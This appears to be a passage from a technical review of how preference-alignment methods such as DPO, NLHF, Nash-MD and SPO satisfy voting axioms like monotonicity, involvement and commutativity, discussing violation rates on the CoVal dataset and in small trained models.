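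### The ballots

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI collected the data. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each. The prompts concern contested questions, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, a language model listed different views of the ideal answer and wrote responses simulating those views, and the researchers picked four at random. These rankings probably contain more disagreement than ordinary preference data, so they are useful for finding violations but a poor guide to how common violations are elsewhere.

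The 1,399 profiles come from 1,078 prompts. Some prompts have two profiles because participants ranked the responses once by personal preference and once by what would be best for the world.

### Changing one ballot

To test monotonicity, Holliday and colleagues moved one response up or down on one annotator's ballot and recomputed the ideal policy. To test involvement, they removed the ballot of an annotator who ranked a response strictly first or last. They call a profile *sensitive* if any such change moves that response's probability by at least 0.01, and count it as a violation if any of those moves is in the wrong direction.

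The table gives the number of violations among sensitive profiles.

| | Mistral Nemo | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF, monotonicity, τ = 0.01 | 14 of 211 (6.6%) | 8 of 171 (4.7%) | 6 of 172 (3.5%) |
| NLHF, involvement, τ = 0.01 | 15 of 148 (10.1%) | 6 of 110 (5.5%) | 5 of 123 (4.1%) |
| DPO, involvement, β = 0.1 | 22 of 158 (13.9%) | 16 of 105 (15.2%) | 21 of 107 (19.6%) |

At these settings, single ballots matter in roughly as many profiles under DPO as under NLHF, so comparing the last two rows is reasonably fair. DPO fails involvement more often than NLHF with all three models. The differences between models are less reliable because they depend on a handful of profiles.

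NLHF failures become rarer as τ grows. Monotonicity failures of this size disappear by τ = 0.05, well below the 1/8 at which the theorem rules them out for rankings like these. Involvement fails at every τ in theory, but from τ = 0.1 upwards no profile had a failure as large as 0.01. The highest involvement failure rate for NLHF, about 18%, comes from Mistral Nemo at τ = 0.0005, a tenth of the smallest value that Munos and colleagues tried.

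DPO's failures are most common at intermediate values of β. These are the results for Mistral Nemo:

| β | Sensitive profiles | Violations | Share of sensitive profiles | Share of all 1,320 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 219 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 160 | 16 | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 22 | 13.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 18 | 21.2% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 68 | 8 | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 26 | 2 | 7.7% | 0.2% |

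This pattern fits the earlier explanation that large failures occur only when a strong default and a strong preference nearly cancel. At β = 0.005, a reward lead of 0.23 is enough to overcome a reference model that favours the other response by a factor of 10²⁰. The policy therefore nearly always gives the response with the highest reward. If that response is a new annotator's first choice, it still has the highest reward after their ranking is added, provided everyone submits a complete ranking. At β = 5, overcoming the same reference ratio would take a reward lead of 230, so the votes rarely matter.

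### Which profiles should count?

The last two columns of the table give quite different impressions. For every setting and model tested, changing one ballot produced a violation in at most 2.6% of all profiles. Holliday and colleagues prefer the rate among sensitive profiles, since they find it "hardly reassuring" if violations are rare only because one ballot rarely changes anything.

In practice, the two rates answer different questions.

 

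To learn how many prompts have this problem, a developer needs the share of all profiles with violations. The share of sensitive profiles with violations is better for judging the method itself, because it leaves out cases where no single ballot could have shown a fault. That share can rise while violations become rarer, though, as it does between β = 0.1 and β = 0.5, where the violations in the table fall from 22 to 18 but the number of sensitive profiles falls by a larger proportion.

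Both rates count a profile, which has about 17 annotators, if even one ballot backfires, so they don't measure the chance that a given person's ballot backfires. However, the involvement test only removes ballots that people cast, so it might miss a violation that a newcomer with a different ranking would cause.

When violations occur, they are large enough to matter. Their median size is around 0.05 to 0.1 for most combinations of axiom and method, and some of DPO's involvement failures are much larger. The medians exclude violations below 0.01 and count only the largest one in each profile, so a typical backfiring ballot does less harm than these medians.

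The problem would remain with thousands of annotators, even though each ballot would matter less, because DPO and NLHF use only the proportions of votes. If a profile had 60 times as many annotators with the same mix of rankings, 60 like-minded newcomers would have exactly the effect that one has here, so the failure would affect a group instead of an individual.

How much it matters how often a method violates an axiom also depends on why one cares about the axiom. Holliday and colleagues describe two views from voting theory. One is that violations are serious only if they happen often enough. The other is that even a rare violation is a sign that the method chooses winners on a mistaken principle, which casts doubt on its other choices too. They think the violations by DPO and NLHF should make us humbler about how well these methods align models with people's preferences, but they don't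 go as far as the second view.

Violations are easier to count in a reward's ranking than in a policy, because every reversed pair is a violation and no threshold is needed. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, count the unanimous and majority preferences that a linear reward reverses. During fitting, their method lets each response's score deviate slightly from the linear formula and penalizes the linear part for comparisons it gets wrong. Only the linear part scores new responses. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, this reduced total violations by 16.12% compared with ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting. Those violations depend partly on what a linear reward can express, whereas the CoVal violations occur even though the policy can be any distribution.

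### Splitting the annotators into two groups

To test commutativity, Holliday and colleagues split each profile's annotators into two groups and applied NLHF to one group and then the other, in both orders. They compared the two final policies by *total variation distance*, the amount of probability, from 0 to 1, that has to move to turn one policy into the other.

At τ = 0.01, between 18% and 21% of profiles had a split for which the training order changed the policy by at least 0.01. Among those profiles, the median distance was at least 0.35 for each model. Training order can therefore matter far more than any one ballot, though partly because the test reorders everyone's votes instead of changing one person's.

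The 18–21% is a lower bound on the share of profiles with such a split. To keep the search manageable, the researchers kept annotators with identical rankings together and skipped profiles with more than 12 distinct rankings. A profile with 12 distinct rankings still has 2,047 possible splits of this kind, and a violation in any one of them is enough for the profile to count. A developer who trains in two stages uses only one split, so the order could be much less likely to matter for that developer.

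### How much depends on the reference model

Holliday and colleagues tested whether the very uneven reference probabilities caused the violations by repeating the analysis with those probabilities smoothed at a temperature of 2. Every type of violation still occurred, although some became smaller.

This is a fairly mild test, because smoothing only reduces a ratio of 10²⁰ between two responses to 10¹⁰. A uniform reference is more informative, and only NLHF's failures remain large when it is used. The CoVal rates for DPO therefore depend heavily on comparing exact texts. If researchers compared whole views instead, DPO might do much better, while NLHF would improve less.

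References can be uneven on datasets other than CoVal. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) measured this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. The difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair had a standard deviation of 46.69, or a factor of about 10²⁰ in probability. The reward's contribution, which is the reward gap divided by β, averaged only 0.20, or a factor of about 1.2. According to the paper, in nearly half of all pairs the reward signal cannot make up for the reference model's preference for the worse response.

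The CoVal probabilities are also shares among only four texts. Users would see a fall from 0.87 to 0.27 only if the model's other responses shifted in the same way. The study uses small base models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, whereas preference training usually starts from a model already fine-tuned on example answers. Applying the rates or sizes to a large commercial model would require new measurements.

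### Training the models

All the rates so far come from exact formulas. Holliday and colleagues also trained the three models with DPO at β = 0.1, separately on each profile where the formula predicted a noticeable change from the reference. Of the 67 involvement violations the formula predicted, 65 appeared in the trained models with a size of at least 0.01: 18 of 19 for Qwen2.5, 20 of 21 for Qwen3, and all 27 for Mistral Nemo.

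This is strong evidence that the violations are not an artefact of the mathematics. But the researchers used pilot runs to choose training settings whose results closely matched the formula. The experiment therefore shows that DPO training *can* reach the predicted policy, but is weaker evidence of how often ordinary training does. The match was worse when they trained Qwen2.5 on all its profiles together.

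Nash-MD was less predictable because of its extreme outliers. Training for 300 steps instead of 100 helped in the pilot runs, but 1,000 steps did not consistently remove the worst mismatches. Models trained with Nash-MD also reproduced the predicted monotonicity and involvement violations less reliably than models trained with DPO.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests one possible reason. It analyses simple self-play, in which a policy trains against its current version. Because the opponent keeps changing, guaranteeing convergence may require strong regularization. The Nash-MD runs used self-play with weak regularization (τ = 0.01). The paper's method avoids this requirement by solving a series of more strongly regularized games, but nobody has tested whether it would remove the CoVal outliers.

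The commutativity runs had a further difficulty because the second stage starts from the first stage's output. Suppose the first stage should give a response probability 10⁻¹² but gives it 10⁻⁹. This error barely changes the total variation distance, but the response starts the second stage with a thousand times the probability it should have. At τ = 0.01, that advantage is equivalent to a seven-percentage-point lead in the share of comparisons it wins. The theory did not predict the sizes of the violations well, but large ones appeared in at least a third of the predicted cases. The researchers didn't look for violations in the other cases.

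These results limit what a proof about the ideal policy can show about the trained one. Suppose training always ends within a total variation distance δ of the ideal policy. Each response's probability can then be off by up to δ, and the change in that probability between two profiles can be off by up to 2δ. A predicted violation of 0.05 is certain to appear in the trained policy only if δ is below 0.025. A trained DPO model could also violate monotonicity by as much as 2δ, even though the ideal policy never does.

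δ was usually small for the DPO runs on single profiles, so the theorems are a good guide there, but it was close to 1 for the worst Nash-MD runs, where the theorems give no guarantee. Nash-MD avoids some of the violations predicted for NLHF, which could be seen as good news. However, Holliday and colleagues point out that researchers have used the good properties of the theoretical equilibrium to argue for Nash-MD in practice, and that this argument is weaker if training doesn't reach the equilibrium.

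### A cycle of colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues extended their Gemma 2 2B experiment to two more simulated votes and a second training method, *self-play preference optimization* (SPO). SPO rewards each sampled answer by the share of annotators who prefer it to the other samples, and should approach a maximal lottery. Like the reward-based runs, the SPO runs had no KL penalty.

| | Reward-based training | SPO |
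|---|---|---|
| The colour vote | almost always Red | almost always Blue |
| The same vote without Green | almost always Blue | almost always Blue |
| Three equal groups in a cycle | always Green | about a third each |

In the first two rows, removing Green reverses the answer under reward-based training and leaves it unchanged under SPO, which matches the theory. In the cycle, the three colours are equally popular, so the annotators' preferences do not favour Green.

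Green won because of chance differences in the sample. With 2,048 simulated comparisons, two colours with equal support typically get fitted rewards that differ by about 0.06. Without a KL penalty, even that gap gives one colour all the probability. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, DPO's default, it would give odds of less than two to one. The extreme result therefore comes from combining a single reward with no regularization.

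The even split under SPO is also weaker evidence than it looks. The SPO run had an added entropy bonus, and the researchers made 10% of each batch a uniform sample of the three colours. Both push the policy towards equal probabilities, which are also the correct answer for this cycle. SPO strongly preferred Blue in the other two votes, so it doesn't always return a uniform distribution, but this doesn't establish that it finds the right mixture when one is needed.

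A better test would be a cycle with unequal majorities, such as the earlier one whose maximal lottery gives Green 60% and the other colours 20% each. A policy would have to respond to the votes to reach those percentages.
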